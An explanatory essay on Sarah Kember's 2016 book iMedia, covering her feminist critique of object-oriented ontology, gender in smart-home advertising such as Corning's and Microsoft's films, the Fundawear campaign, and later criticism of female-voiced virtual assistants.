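# Sarah Kember's "iMedia: The Gendering of Objects, Environments and Smart Materials" (2016)

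## What is "iMedia", and why does it attack philosophies of objects?

*iMedia: The Gendering of Objects, Environments and Smart Materials* is a 122-page book by Sarah Kember, Professor of New Technologies of Communication at Goldsmiths, University of London. Palgrave Macmillan published it under Palgrave Pivot, its label for short books. The hardback came out on 6 December 2015, with the imprint year 2016, and the e-book in April 2016. Kember writes about smart technology, such as phones, watches, appliances and building materials that contain sensors and computers. She uses "iMedia" to mean smart, networked media together with the industry and theory around them. She argues that the companies selling this technology tell stories about the future that hide gender and power, and that a group of philosophers who write about objects risk helping them.

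*iMedia* (Kember, 2016) mixes several kinds of writing. It begins with a preface on the letter "i" and an introduction on objects, environments and materials. The rest of the book consists of, in order, the first part of a manifesto, on glass and Cinderella; an essay called "Ubiquitous Women"; an excerpt from a novel, *A Day in the Life of Janet Smart*; the second part of the manifesto, on writing; another excerpt from the novel; and a seven-page conclusion. The attack on philosophers of objects is mostly in the thirteen-page introduction.

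Kember had been writing about technology for nearly two decades by 2016. Her Goldsmiths staff page, *Professor Sarah Kember*, lists *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* (2003), on feminism and the meeting of biology and computer science, and *Life after New Media* (2012), written with Joanna Zylinska. The latter's subtitle is *Mediation as a Vital Process*, and mediation is again the central idea in *iMedia*. Kember also writes novels, and with thirteen others she wrote *Principles of Robotics*, a UK statement on regulating robots that the journal Connection Science published in 2017.

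### Some terms

Ubiquitous computing is computing built into everyday objects and surroundings instead of separate machines. The research programme began at Xerox PARC, a corporate laboratory in California, and the smart home is one of its results.

Mediation is the way media, writing and tools shape what people see and know. A photograph of a street mediates it, because the photographer chose where to stand and when to press the shutter. Much of Kember's criticism concerns descriptions of the world that look as though nobody made them.

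Ontology is the study of what exists, and epistemology is the study of knowledge, including who has it and from what position. An ontologist might ask what a smart refrigerator is, while an epistemologist might ask who described it, for whom, and what the describer was badly placed to notice. Kember thinks that media theorists have largely given up epistemological questions. Gotkin (2016), in *Review of iMedia*, quotes her summary of the change as a turn "from structure to scale, epistemology to ontology" and from subjects to things-in-themselves.

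Kember therefore fears disembodied knowledge, meaning knowledge presented as if no particular person, with a body and a social position, had produced it. Dourish and Mainwaring (2012), in *Ubicomp's Colonial Impulse*, give an example from ubiquitous computing. They report that many projects for the home failed because researchers assumed that homes work much like their own offices, and that replacing the desks with sofas would turn an office into a prototype home. Drawing on feminist theory, they argue that dominant groups tend to present their own position as universal, which hides differences. Kember calls the result masculinism when the position presented as neutral is a man's.

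### What the "i" stands for

Kember's preface, "A Tale of Smoke and Mirrors or Where is the i in iMedia?", opens with Wikipedia's entry on the phrase "smoke and mirrors". The entry covers stage magic and also a habit among programmers of demonstrating software that does not exist yet, for instance at a trade show.

She then reproduces a thread from an Apple user forum, replacing the users' names with letters. In October 2010 someone asks what the "i" in iPod and iPad means. One user replies that it meant "internet" when Apple launched the iMac, and that it no longer stands for anything. Others suggest "individual", "intelligent", "interactive", "interim" (from Steve Jobs's joking title of iCEO) and, in June 2012, "injoyable". Another user remembers a slide from Jobs's 1998 presentation that listed "internet", "individual", "instruct", "inform" and "inspire".

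Kember concludes that the "i" has no definitive meaning. In the preface, she calls even the origin of the "i" in "internet" uncertain, according to the anthropologist Younes Saramifar, who quotes the line in his 2016 review for the LSE Review of Books. The thread hardly supports that, since several of its users trace the letter to the 1998 launch. It does show that people now use the letter to stand for whatever they like about the product, regardless of its origin.

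The "i" is also the first-person pronoun, and Kember expands on it in a diagram. In Saramifar's account, the diagram breaks the "i" into four terms: "in/determinable", "invisible information infrastructure", "intelligent intelligence" and "intervention". Her abstract for the preface partly explains how they connect. The infrastructure of networks and data behind smart devices appears as an object with no subject, and whether anyone can intervene in it depends on whether criticism survives or gives way to consensus. Saramifar reads the diagram as a warning that tracing what exists is not enough, because ethics and politics also shape what comes to exist.

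But Kember asks who claims to see this invisible infrastructure. Her answer is the theorist of imedia, who describes a world without an "i" while leaving his own "i" out of the description.

### Lists that nobody wrote

Kember has in mind object-oriented ontologists, above all the philosopher Graham Harman, who founded the movement, and Ian Bogost, a videogame scholar and designer. In *What is Object-Oriented Ontology?*, Bogost defines it for general readers as the view that nothing has special status and everything exists equally, including plumbers, cotton, bonobos, DVD players and sandstone. He wants to avoid both breaking things down into ever smaller parts, as scientists do, and treating them as products of human society. His position rests on a complaint that philosophers since Kant have privileged human experience too much. Kember nicknames the movement "OOPs theory", a pun on its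 other name, object-oriented philosophy.

Bogost fills his book *Alien Phenomenology* (2012) with lists of unrelated things. FoAM's *Alien Phenomenology*, a set of reading notes, quotes the book at length. Bogost writes that only "the gentle knot of the comma" joins the items in a list, rather than logic, power or usefulness. He thinks lists can free readers from "the prison of representation" because they are so inexpressive. He also built a program, the Latour Litanizer, that strings together the titles of random Wikipedia articles, and he says it removes both author and reader from the choice of items.

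Kember answers with her own list, which includes the smart bra, the driverless car, the drone, the smart toilet, Siri and "Google Glass (RIP)", and ends in an ellipsis. She calls it "authored and incomplete" and implies that Bogost's lists are too. Listing is a literary tradition, with Georges Perec's novel *Life A User's Manual* as its high point. Perec could push beyond storytelling, but only within a piece of writing. Kember reads Bogost as wanting his lists to be things rather than language.

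Her main evidence is an incident from 2010, when Bogost organised a symposium on object-oriented ontology at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Behar, who attended, describes the incident in *An Introduction to OOF* (2016). For the symposium's website, Bogost wrote an "image toy" that searched the photo site Flickr for pictures tagged "object", "thing" or "stuff" and showed one at random. A dean at a women's college looked at the site, saw a woman in a bunny suit, and concluded that the philosophy was all about objectification. Bogost then changed the search to exclude anything tagged "sexy", "woman" or "girl".

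Kember objects mostly to the way Bogost tells this story in his book. He puts "female" in brackets before "colleague" and again before "dean", which she thinks shows who he means to share the joke with. He then asks whether women, girls and sexiness are to have no place in being "alongside chipmunks, lighthouses and galoshes". She allows that he tells the story with some irony. Bogost himself calls the toy sexist and says that white men made up 89 per cent of the conference.

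The incident is better evidence about authorship than about Bogost's attitude. Flickr's users chose the tags, Bogost chose which tags to search for, and after the complaint he chose which to exclude. At each stage a person decided what counted as an object. Behar makes a similar point about the Latour Litanizer. She argues that it needed no filter because Wikipedia has few articles about women, and by one estimate only about 10 per cent of its contributors are women. Removing the author from the final selection left earlier authors' choices in place.

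*The Uses of Object-Oriented Ontology*, a 2012 blog essay, had already made Kember's point that these lists have authors. Its appendix copies out the lists in *Alien Phenomenology* page by page. Enchiladas, kudzu and gypsum recur, which suggests that the lists reflect one man's taste more than the variety of the universe. The essay also points to a contradiction in writing a book to persuade human readers that humans have no special status.

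### From scale to the market

Kember next argues that such lists show scale, the mere size of things from particles to planets, but leave out structure, meaning social hierarchies such as gender. A list of an atom, an alpaca and a plumber shows that they differ in size and kind, but not who employs the plumber or why most plumbers are men. Kember argues that Bogost fails to attend to structural inequality because he emphasizes scale and sees politics and critique as human self-absorption. She finds the same gap in a story by Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen of Google about a day in a smart apartment.

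Kember connects philosophy to business by arguing that making a fetish of objects "serves to align markets and metaphysics". Companies want novelty, and a theory full of fascinating objects suits them better than one about who made the objects and who benefits. She is careful to call the theory only "compatible, if not necessarily complicit" with the goals of industry. Genova (2018), in *Smart writing*, a review for the journal Radical Philosophy, makes the charge more strongly, describing a "disturbing complicity" between the media industry and the theorists.

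Kember can defend only the weaker version, because she does not show that any company used object-oriented ontology or that any of the philosophers set out to help sell phones. Other critics had the same suspicion, including a PopMatters reviewer of *Alien Phenomenology*, who thought it a curious coincidence that philosophers were praising objects at a time of mass consumerism. But compatibility is a weak connection, since someone could believe that all things equally exist and also campaign against Apple without contradiction.

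### Harman, Bennett and Haraway

Kember objects to Harman's position as an "unseen, all-seeing I". He complains that philosophers, preoccupied with the gap between the mind and the world, have left it to physicists to say what happens when rocks hit wood or fire melts glass, and he wants philosophy to reclaim those questions. Kember calls this kind of ambition "physics envy". In her reading, Harman never writes about the wood itself, but about how philosophy might be reoriented to speak of wood and about his own place in a line of great philosophers.

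Kember compares Harman with Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of science best known for her writing on the cyborg. Both draw on Alfred North Whitehead, who described the world in terms of processes and relations. Haraway combines Whitehead with Michel Foucault's work on how power and knowledge produce each other, so her account of things always includes who is in a position to know them. Harman uses Whitehead without Foucault, and in Kember's view this leaves politics out of his account.

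The comparison also helps to explain why she calls the theory masculine as well as male-dominated. The charge of male dominance rests on counts. Behar reports that only one of the nine speakers at the 2010 symposium was a woman, and that *The Speculative Turn*, a large anthology of the wider movement, has one female contributor across its twenty-five chapters. Calling the theory masculine requires an argument about the form of the knowledge, and Behar points to a source for one in Evelyn Fox Keller's work on gender and science. Keller describes an ideal of objectivity that keeps the knower strictly apart from the thing known, and shows how scientists came to regard that separation as manly. On this argument, a woman can write in a masculinist way and a man can avoid doing so.

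Kember therefore criticises feminists too. Jane Bennett, a political theorist, argued in *Vibrant Matter* (2010) that man-made things have a small but real power to affect people. According to *Kember 2016*, a reader's notes on *iMedia*, Kember finds this compatible with object-oriented ontology and calls it "reactionary and foundationalist" because Bennett replaces suspicion and critique with generosity, which switches sides in an old opposition but leaves the opposition in place. Behar is kinder to Bennett and finds thoughtful political implications in her encounters with ordinary things such as litter on a pavement.

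Kember instead wants boundary work, which means deciding where the lines between things, people and categories lie, and answering for those decisions. She says that an ethics and politics of imedia happen in such decisions, and that without them politics will "default to the mainstream". Bogost's filter is a small example, because somebody had to write the line of code that separated "woman" from "object". Kember thinks people can't do without such lines, but she wants them to admit to drawing them.

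Kember takes Haraway as her model because Haraway writes openly as a writer and invents figures that unsettle old boundaries, such as the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine. Kember sees writing as a way to reinvent the world "without having to affirm or deny it", an alternative to both Bennett's affirmation and plain critique.

### How well the criticism holds up

Object-oriented ontologists have an answer to the charge that they flatten everything. Bogost's formula is that "all things equally exist, yet they do not exist equally". Kember quotes it but does not dwell on it. In *Understanding the "Experience" of Objects*, Bogost states that he means things are equal in existence, not in value. He defended the point in a June 2012 mailing list exchange, which Gratton (2012) preserves in *Meillassoux / Harman*. Davin Heckman, a fellow subscriber, worried that a theory whose only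 claim about each thing is that it exists would resemble a market that turns everything into dollars. Bogost replied that the idea of equal existence does not require anyone to reduce what can be known about a thing to the fact that it exists.

So it would be unfair to say that Bogost thinks a woman matters no more than a lighthouse. But Kember's own complaint is about hierarchy, which his formula does not address. To explain how things exist unequally, he contrasts a funeral pyre with an aardvark, and a shell with a rugby ball. The things in each pair differ in kind, but neither has power over the other.

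In the extracts that FoAM collected, Bogost credits feminist and postcolonial studies with teaching people that British men are worth no more than anyone else. But he also dismisses the philosophies he opposes as leaving behind "a slug's trail of identity politics", which is close to the attitude Kember attributes to him.

Kember's claim that these philosophers leave out mediation is less convincing. *Object-Oriented Ontology's Endless Ethics*, a review of Bogost's book, explains that they see mediation everywhere, so that a billiard ball's contact with the cushion is as mediated as a person's encounter with a tree. Harman holds that objects withdraw, so nothing, philosophers included, ever has full access to anything else. Bogost calls human-centredness "unavoidable" for humans. Neither is claiming to see the world directly. But if everything mediates everything, the word no longer singles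 out what Kember cares about, which is particular people using particular media for their own purposes. Her criticism works better against Bogost's claims for lists, where he does write as if the author could step aside, than against the theory as a whole.

More generally, Saramifar observes that Kember does not examine Bogost's and Harman's theories in depth, but instead criticises their politics as male philosophers. He writes that Bogost's remark about chipmunks and galoshes may be inelegant, but "one cannot dismiss a philosophical approach because of its rhetoric". He is right, because a bad joke does not make Bogost's claims about what exists false.

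Kember could reply that her target is what the theory leaves out, and that the joke only shows where to look. The strength of this reply depends on what a theory of existence should include. A geologist can reasonably leave gender out of an account of sandstone, but Bogost lists plumbers, tort law and love affairs alongside sandstone, and it is hard to say much about those without mentioning power. The more human institutions he includes, the more the omission matters. Even then, it shows that the theory is incomplete, not that it is false.

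Some feminists have drawn that conclusion and kept the theory's starting point. Behar edited *Object-Oriented Feminism* (2016), a collection that grew out of conference panels between 2010 and 2014. She accepts that humans are objects among other objects, but does not find this liberating, because others have long treated women, people of colour and the poor as things to use. If being an object often involves being used, a philosophy of objects ought to be able to study exploitation, and Behar thinks feminists should make it do so. Rebekah Sheldon's review of the collection, *You Can't Have Me* (2017), stresses that it critiques object-oriented ontology from within, rather than being object-oriented ontology "done by women".

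Kember and Behar also disagree about the bunny suit. Kember takes Bogost's question about women and galoshes as a sneer, while Behar takes it literally and thinks the answer matters. Behar would have left the woman on the website and made the philosophers discuss her. She argues that by filtering out the pictures, Bogost kept the symposium respectable but removed the best evidence that a philosophy of objects has to deal with objectification.

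## How do technology companies picture the smart home, and where do women appear in it?

Kember criticizes technology companies, as she does the philosophers, for describing a world without saying who made it or who does the work in it. Her evidence includes three stories about daily life in the near future. Two Google executives describe an apartment without stating the resident's sex, while promotional films by Microsoft and the glass manufacturer Corning show a woman in the kitchen. Larger studies support Kember's claim that smart home marketing overlooks housework, but they give less support to the idea that women usually appear in it as cooks.

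### The automated apartment

Kember reproduces a passage from *The New Digital Age* (2013), by Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and Jared Cohen, its director of ideas. The passage takes "you" through a morning at home. You control the temperature, humidity, music and lighting with flicks of the wrist and spoken instructions. An automated closet fetches a freshly cleaned suit because your calendar shows an important meeting. The news follows you down the hallway as a hologram, and in the kitchen there is coffee and a pastry from a humidity-controlled oven. A central computer suggests chores for the housekeeping robots, and you approve them all. It also predicts that the coffee will run out next Wednesday and points you to a larger container on sale online.

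Kember calls the resident "a neutralized citizen" and the story "casually sexed". Kitchens, chores, shopping and coffee mornings have long been associated with women, and she thinks Schmidt and Cohen barely acknowledge this. The resident does almost none of the laundry, cooking, cleaning and shopping in their passage, only approving a list and deciding which coffee to buy. Robots clean, but Schmidt and Cohen don't explain who washed the suit or put the pastry in the oven.

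The "you" in the passage could be anyone, including a man who lives alone, so we can't tell whether Schmidt and Cohen imagined a man or a woman. But they treat housework as a scheduling problem that takes up nobody's time, so they never ask who used to do it. This is what Kember means when she says that they, like Bogost, leave out structural inequality.

### A woman cooking on glass

Corning's video "A Day Made of Glass" came out in 2011 and quickly became popular on YouTube. Gizmodo's *A beautiful but creepy vision of the “smart glass” future* described it a month later. The characters live among touchscreens, smart windows and glass stoves. Their phones connect to appliances, televisions and bendable computer screens, and when they place a phone on a glass surface, its contents appear there in a larger size. As one woman walks outdoors, giant pictures of her leap up the walls of buildings.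 In a shop, she sees pictures of herself in clothes she might want to try on.

Kember is more interested in the kitchen. Saramifar summarises a scene in which a woman sees her work schedule on "architectural display glass" while she cooks on the same material. The scene appears to come from the Corning video, which Kember describes in detail. The glass brings the woman's paid work into the kitchen without relieving her of the cooking. In Saramifar's account, Kember thinks glass disperses women across everyday routines and finally returns them to their usual roles at home.

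Genova makes a similar point in *Smart writing*, describing the characters in the Corning and Microsoft videos as neutralised and "loosely sexed", even though the videos bring back traditional gender roles. The two descriptions are compatible because a film's captions can be only about glass while its director casts a woman as the person who cooks.

The Gizmodo writer noticed surveillance rather than gender and compared the film to a panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch every inmate. The writer still wanted some of the technology, especially the surface that enlarges a phone's display. The shop scene supports either reading, since the system watches a customer and shows her, a woman, her own body.

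### Janet and her husband

The Microsoft video divides household roles more plainly. re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, described it in the announcement for Kember's 2015 talk, "Smart Cities, Gender and Privacy". In the film, set in Microsoft's prototype future home, "Janet" bakes bread on a smart cooking platter, and her husband listens to music on a sophisticated hi-fi system with his feet on the living-room table. The platter may make baking easier, but Janet still does the baking, while her husband's new equipment is for relaxing.

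The conference organisers suggested that traditional roles might be a way to calm people's fear of unfamiliar technology. Ketchum's *Kitchen Bytes* (2023) makes a similar argument about advertisements for kitchen computers, which date back to machines such as the ECHO IV of 1966. Advertisers have a reason to keep the rest of the kitchen familiar when they ask people to accept a computer in it.

American companies had long sold household technology to women by promising them less work. Rottinghaus's *The Old is New Again in Tomorrow's Smart Homes* describes how General Electric, Monsanto and Frigidaire told suburban housewives after the Second World War that machines would free them from unpaid housework. In the 1956 promotional film "Design for Dreaming", a woman sets Frigidaire's automatic kitchen to bake a cake and sings that she is free to have fun around the clock. She mimes tennis, golf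 and sunbathing until a bell calls her back to the finished cake, still responsible for the baking even though the kitchen has done it.

Rottinghaus contrasts these promises with newer promotions for internet-connected devices, which offer help balancing paid work and home life instead of an escape from work. The schedule beside the stove is a good example.

A simpler explanation for Janet than a strategy of reassurance is that the filmmakers may not have thought about who should bake. The New Inquiry's *Bad Housekeeping* argues that futurists in general can imagine new machines but not new social arrangements. It quotes the journalist Rose Eveleth, who asked why people picturing a kitchen full of incredible technology cannot imagine "anything more interesting than a woman making dinner alone". The films don't reveal which explanation is right, but viewers see the same division of labour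 either way.

Amazon's advertising for its Echo speaker also makes it unclear whether the home it shows exists yet. In *A Home with a Future*, Hernan and Ramirez-Figueroa (2023) call such advertising "vague fiction" because it blurs the present and the future. Amazon's posters in late 2017 combined a photograph of the speaker with hand-drawn sketches that turned it into a baking tray, a baby bottle, a lipstick or a paint bucket. Amazon said an earlier campaign was inspired by real users' stories, some of them from more than 43,000 customer reviews. Meanwhile, customers were posting about devices that misheard them and put "hunk of poo" on the shopping list.

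A "house of the future" is openly speculative. American companies used the label so heavily in the 1930s that the public stopped taking it seriously. Westinghouse's Home of Tomorrow, built in 1934, could supposedly do the work of 864 servants at the flip of a switch. In 1956, General Electric and Westinghouse instead told Americans that many families were already "living better electrically", and Hernan and Ramirez-Figueroa think Amazon does much the same. This approach resembles the "smoke and mirrors" in Kember's preface.

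Like Kember, Hernan and Ramirez-Figueroa conclude that Silicon Valley combines new devices with nostalgia for older social forms, including outdated ideas about women's work and leisure. They studied different advertisements but used the same method, a close reading of a few campaigns.

### Why Cinderella?

Kember's chapter on glass, "Remember Cinderella", which Saramifar considers the heart of the book, tries to explain why such scenes can look neutral. In *iMedia Manifesto Part I*, Kember (2016) calls glass "the ubiquitous imaterial of the day", where an imaterial is a material that acts as a medium while seeming not to be there.

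Kember starts from the fact that people look through glass and seldom at it. In a line that Saramifar quotes, she writes that glass makes "everything clear" and in doing so "obscures its own agency as a mediator". An architect who places a window decides what the people inside can see, but they experience it simply as a view of the street. A glass display involves many more decisions. In Corning's shop, somebody, or somebody's software, has to choose which clothes the woman sees herself wearing.

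Companies present this clarity as a kind of equality, since glass shows everyone the same thing. Kember calls it "a great leveler", but she does not accept that seeing the same thing makes people equal. A kitchen display would show Janet and her husband the same recipe, but that would not make him cook. In a passage that Genova quotes, Kember writes that the design and working of glass are "never neutral but rather imbricated in power and social divisions". Genova adds that the equality companies offer amounts to access to the market.

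Kember says that glass has also taken on physical properties of plastic, as in the bendable screens in Corning's film. Companies promote it as an "intelligent skin" that covers and protects objects, surroundings and people. She calls these people "data subjects", the legal term for those whose personal data someone else holds. A surface that responds to touch can also record it, and so collect information about the people it protects. Saramifar explains that Kember sees smart materials and their users as changing together, which she calls "becoming-with".

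Kember then turns to Cinderella, who does the dirty work of the household until a glass slipper identifies her to the prince. Kember writes that glass once made a world that featured Cinderella and her slipper, but in the world it is making now, glass plays both parts. Like Cinderella, it works in the house "unloved and un-seen". Like the slipper, it fits itself to a body, and Kember imagines it finally turning into the bodies it protects. She therefore calls glass a "fantasy figure of feminine and feminized labor".

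People notice glass mainly when it is dirty and housework mainly when nobody has done it, so an advertiser can show a gleaming kitchen without making viewers wonder who cleaned it. A home covered in touchscreens would also collect fingerprints that somebody would have to wipe off. Hernan and Ramirez-Figueroa describe a related idea from the design researcher Sara Ilstedt Hjelm, who calls ubiquitous technology doubly invisible. The devices fade into daily routine and the assumptions behind them pass as common sense, which makes both difficult to oppose.

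The metaphor is only suggestive as an account of women's labour, however. Glass does not get tired or lose pay, and its transparency has nothing to do with gender. Unseen work is not always women's work either; the work of sewer workers and miners also goes unseen. The Corning film is also an awkward example of a material that goes unnoticed. Its characters may look straight through the glass, but the company named glass in the title and wanted viewers to think about it.

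Genova, who is broadly sympathetic, instead points out that phrases such as "glass itself" can sound like the philosophy of things-in-themselves that Kember opposes. Kember defends herself by siding with the design theorist Ezio Manzini, for whom the important question is what glass does rather than what it is.

### Studies of larger samples

Kember chose her examples, so she could have found women in futuristic kitchens even if such images were rare. Researchers who set rules for collecting their material give a better idea of how typical Janet is.

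In *Attuning smart home scripts to household and energy care*, Chambers (2022) analysed 36 promotional texts from 2019 to 2022: ten brochures, eight marketing reports, ten advertisements and other videos, and eight blogs or company web pages. She found them by searching Google in English for phrases such as "smart home" and "connected home". She asked whether companies had responded to earlier feminist criticism and concluded that they largely had not. They still disregarded the variety of real households and failed to address the burden of housework on women. Her analysis is qualitative and her sample small, so it is better suited to identifying recurring themes than to measuring how common they are.

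Chambers also summarises earlier research by Yolande Strengers and colleagues, whose 2016 Australian study found that promotional images increasingly showed women using smart devices but rarely showed housework. In 2020, they identified seven qualities that online and magazine articles attached to smart homes, including beauty, fun, control, convenience and peace of mind. A fairer division of chores was not among them. According to The New Inquiry, Strengers also found that a decade of smart home advertisements rarely mentioned cooking, cleaning, laundry or childcare. The sociologist Anne-Jorunn Berg had already observed in the 1990s that the planned smart house would not do housework.

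These findings support Kember's general complaint but suggest that some of her examples are not typical. If advertisers seldom show cooking, then Janet baking bread and the woman at Corning's glass stove are unusual. Schmidt and Cohen's apartment, where the chores get done but no one is shown doing them, is more representative.

Architectural photographs usually leave out the residents too. In *The smart home* (2025), Sara Sadati Far and Agnieszka Leszczynski collected 321 realistic, wide-angle images labelled as smart homes, which six architectural outlets, including Dwell and ArchDaily, published online between 2018 and 2020. Smart technology was visible in 37 per cent of the images. They saw none in the other 63 per cent and assumed it was hidden behind walls or inside cabinets. People and pets were largely absent from both groups, and living rooms were the most common setting.

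They then examined twelve of the images closely, six from each group. Where devices were visible, the rooms looked lived-in, with books in untidy piles and toys on the floor, which made the technology seem to belong in an ordinary family home. Where devices were out of sight, the rooms were sparse and spotless. Sadati Far and Leszczynski read these interiors as a promise of luxury, in which technology has already dealt with daily mess and drudgery. This is close to Kember's argument about glass, since the viewer sees a perfect room but neither the technology nor the housework.

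But the study provides little evidence about where women appear. The researchers recorded whether people were present but not their gender, and architectural photographers often prefer empty rooms. For comparison, they also took their idea of an ordinary home from a single picture they found through Google. The images are good evidence that housework disappears from the advertised smart home, but they can't show whether advertisers expect women to do it.

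More recent marketing weakens Kember's claim about who appears in the smart home. *Why 'smart' in smart homes should be plural?* (*Convergence*, 2026) reports that companies have begun to show more varied bodies, families and domestic arrangements. It cites a 2025 study by Chen and others, probably *Imaginative gender roles of care in the smart home* by Chen, Liu and Bian, which first appeared online in February 2024. That paper, a qualitative analysis of advertisements in China, found that they invited both men and women to use technology to care for their families.

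Even so, Chen and colleagues found that the same advertising reinforced stereotypes about who provides care at home. They attribute this partly to Chinese family traditions and public debate, so their results may not apply to the American companies that Kember criticises. They also blame the shortage of women in the technology industry, which is not unique to China. The Convergence article is similarly cautious about the more varied households that companies now show, because their idea of a smart home, with ever more sophisticated and better-connected devices, has stayed the same since the 1980s.

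## Are smart devices and virtual assistants sexist, as Kember says?

Kember criticises smart products as well as their advertisements. Calling a product sexist can mean that its makers relied on a stereotype, that users recognise the stereotype, or that the product leaves women worse off. There is good evidence that companies built virtual assistants around a stereotype of the obliging woman, and that listeners judge synthetic voices in stereotyped ways. There is much less evidence that this makes anyone treat women worse. Researchers find that men usually manage the devices in smart homes while women still do more of the ordinary housework, but that division is older than the devices.

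### Women everywhere

The third chapter of *iMedia* is called "Ubiquitous Women: Everywhere, Everyware and Everywear". "Everyware" is another name for ubiquitous computing, and "everywear" is a pun on wearable technology. In Gotkin's summary, Kember thinks imedia subordinates women because they are ubiquitous in it, not despite being so. She objects to the roles women are given, so a company would not meet her objection by putting twice as many women in its films if all of them were cooking. Critics of technology more often complain that women are missing, as they were from Bogost's website after he filtered them out.

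Saramifar quotes Kember's term "re-traditionalization of the gender role", which means that new technology puts people back into old gender roles. This is a strong claim because it assumes that those roles had begun to disappear. To prove it, a researcher would have to show that couples shared work more evenly before they bought smart devices than afterwards.

Palgrave's description of Kember's book calls smart objects "often sexist" without explaining which ones or why. It mentions smartphones, tablets, Google Glass, face recognition and robot nurses. Kember's introduction adds the smart bra and the augmented reality mirror, which lays digital images over a reflection. In a passage from the conclusion, reproduced in *Kember 2016*, she mocks "networked mirrors, toasters and toilets, vibrating pants, exploding bras and the like".

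Kember chooses silly examples deliberately. *Uncloaking humour* (Kember, 2015), a short article in the journal New Formations, calls smart media a "newly sexist theatre of the absurd" and describes its sexism as ironic and parodic. Such sexism is hard to criticise because a company that sells vibrating underwear as a bit of fun can dismiss any critic as unable to take a joke. Kember proposes using humour against it, though she admits the method is imperfect.

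### The case of Fundawear

The vibrating pants are probably Fundawear, which the condom brand Durex Australia launched in 2013 with the advertising agency Havas. When one partner strokes a phone screen, an app sends a signal through a server to the other partner's phone, which sets off small motors woven into that partner's underwear. According to Campaign Brief's *Durex Fundawear allows lovers to touch over the internet in latest campaign*, the developers matched the number and arrangement of the motors to the density of nerves in each part of the body.

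Saramifar reports that Kember finds Fundawear sexist and regressive because it reproduces women as a ubiquitous "sexual object", a phrase from the chapter's opening page. He objects that she leaves no room for a woman who might enjoy being a sexual object, and he calls her criticism "more radical than is required". He adds that he may disagree partly because he is a man.

His objection works if Kember means that the garment itself is sexist, because she then has to explain what is wrong with something a woman chooses to wear and likes. But if she means that women are presented as sexual objects everywhere, one wearer's enjoyment doesn't refute her. A woman can enjoy Fundawear with her partner and still be tired of seeing women presented that way in advertisements.

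The product's design does little to support Kember's argument, because it works the same way for both partners. Digiday's *Durex's new app gives couples remote sexy time* explains that each partner could send vibrations to the other. The range consisted of knickers, a bra and boxer shorts, according to Protein's *Fundawear*, so a man could receive the vibrations as easily as a woman. Saramifar's review leaves this out and describes only a user whose stimulation someone else controls. The product could still be advertised or used in a one-sided way, but Kember would need evidence of either.

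The fashion designer Billie Whitehouse created Fundawear with the engineer Ben Moir. Having a woman as its designer does not rule out sexism, since Kember thinks women can be masculinist too.

Very few people can have worn Fundawear. Whitehouse says in Insider Trends' *Wearable Experiments' Billie Whitehouse on the fashion of the future* that it was a promotional campaign, for which Durex wanted 30 to 40 units to send out for people to try. Campaign Brief explains that Durex had a marketing problem, because only 35 per cent of young Australians mentioned it when asked to name a condom brand. Campaign Brief Asia's *Wired Magazine names Durex Fundawear as a need to know tech trend* later reported that the brand's parent company was developing Fundawear for mass production. However, the first product that Whitehouse and Moir's own company sold to consumers was a pair of yoga tights, according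 to ASI's *Fashion's Finest Minds*.

The campaign, however, had more than two million YouTube views in four days. Almost everyone who encountered Fundawear did so on film, which suggests that Kember should have criticized the images rather than the underwear.

One reader who commented under Campaign Brief's article had the more practical worry that anyone could pick up a friend's phone and touch the screen without the wearer knowing who it was. People consent to being touched by a particular person, and the phone's signal doesn't show who is holding it. Men and women both face this risk, though it may not affect them equally.

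### Siri and the critics who came later

Virtual assistants play only a small part in the documented parts of *iMedia*. Kember includes Siri and speech recognition in the introduction's list of smart things, and says that Schmidt and Cohen's story of the automated apartment relies on speech recognition and other systems "whose existence is not yet complete". Her conclusion mentions "mishearing communication devices", and the novel includes a joke about speech recognition. These remarks are about whether the technology works, not about the sex of its voice. The familiar feminist criticism of Siri and Alexa comes from other writers, most of whom published after her.

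Hester argues in *Technology becomes her* (2017) that digital assistants automate what people have traditionally regarded as women's work, especially clerical and service jobs. She describes a billboard advertising Microsoft's assistant, Cortana, as a "she" who would learn and remember what you like. Siri already had a male voice setting, but Hester notes that companies usually advertised assistants with female voices.

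Microsoft had a commercial reason to make its assistant female. Derek Connell, a senior vice president there, said that in the company's research both men and women preferred a younger woman as their assistant "by a country mile", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Siri, what can you tell us about gender roles?*. If customers prefer a young woman's voice because they are used to young women working as secretaries, a company that gives them what they want will reproduce the stereotype, even if nobody there thinks women ought to do that job.

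Strengers and Kennedy (2020), in *The Smart Wife*, extend the argument from secretaries to wives. They examine devices that do "wifework", the domestic responsibilities traditionally left to wives, and identify the 1950s housewife as the main model for these devices. She is white, middle-class, heterosexual and nurturing, and keeps a spotless home. Their examples include more than voices, and Strengers points out in BroadAgenda that people often name their robot vacuum cleaners Rosie, after the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. Strengers thinks companies chose feminine personas partly because most people find a woman's voice comforting and partly because inventors wanted something compliant and unthreatening.

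In Monash Lens' *Help or hindrance?*, Strengers says the trouble is that the assistant "portrays a particular type, and does that en masse around the world". She does not object to female voices as such. Her point is close to Kember's about ubiquity, although Strengers has a more specific target. An obliging manner seems like one character's trait in a film secretary, but it begins to look like a rule about women when it is repeated in millions of homes.

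UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, took up the criticism in its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title was one of Siri's replies when a user called it a slut. Apple has since removed that reply. Frogtech's *Having Siri, other IAs female by default is sexist, says UN* reports that UNESCO was particularly concerned about children, who encounter assistants early. An assistant with a woman's voice obeys blunt commands, whatever the speaker's tone. UNESCO argued that this signals that women are docile and eager to please, and that in many communities it reinforces the belief that women will tolerate poor treatment.

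Apple changed Siri's reply, and in 2021 it also stopped giving new English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose one when they set up a device. Criticism of default voices from 2017 to 2020 therefore describes past practice, at least for Siri in English.

But letting people choose a voice creates its own problem. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem in an AI agent that helps run live and online events. After the designers had settled on a default voice, a faculty member asked whether they could offer a female one. If the two versions had the same personality, people would be choosing between them on gender alone. If the designers made the female version warmer or more deferential, they would be building a stereotype into it. They could avoid this only by deliberately deciding how the two characters should differ and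 then checking that they did.

### What listeners hear

There is fairly good evidence that people notice gender in a machine's voice and draw conclusions from it. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* cites 2025 research by Duan, McNeese and Li as showing that vocal cues alone can make people judge a computer's competence and expertise in stereotyped ways. On this evidence, companies can't make an assistant neutral just by changing its voice and keeping its words the same.

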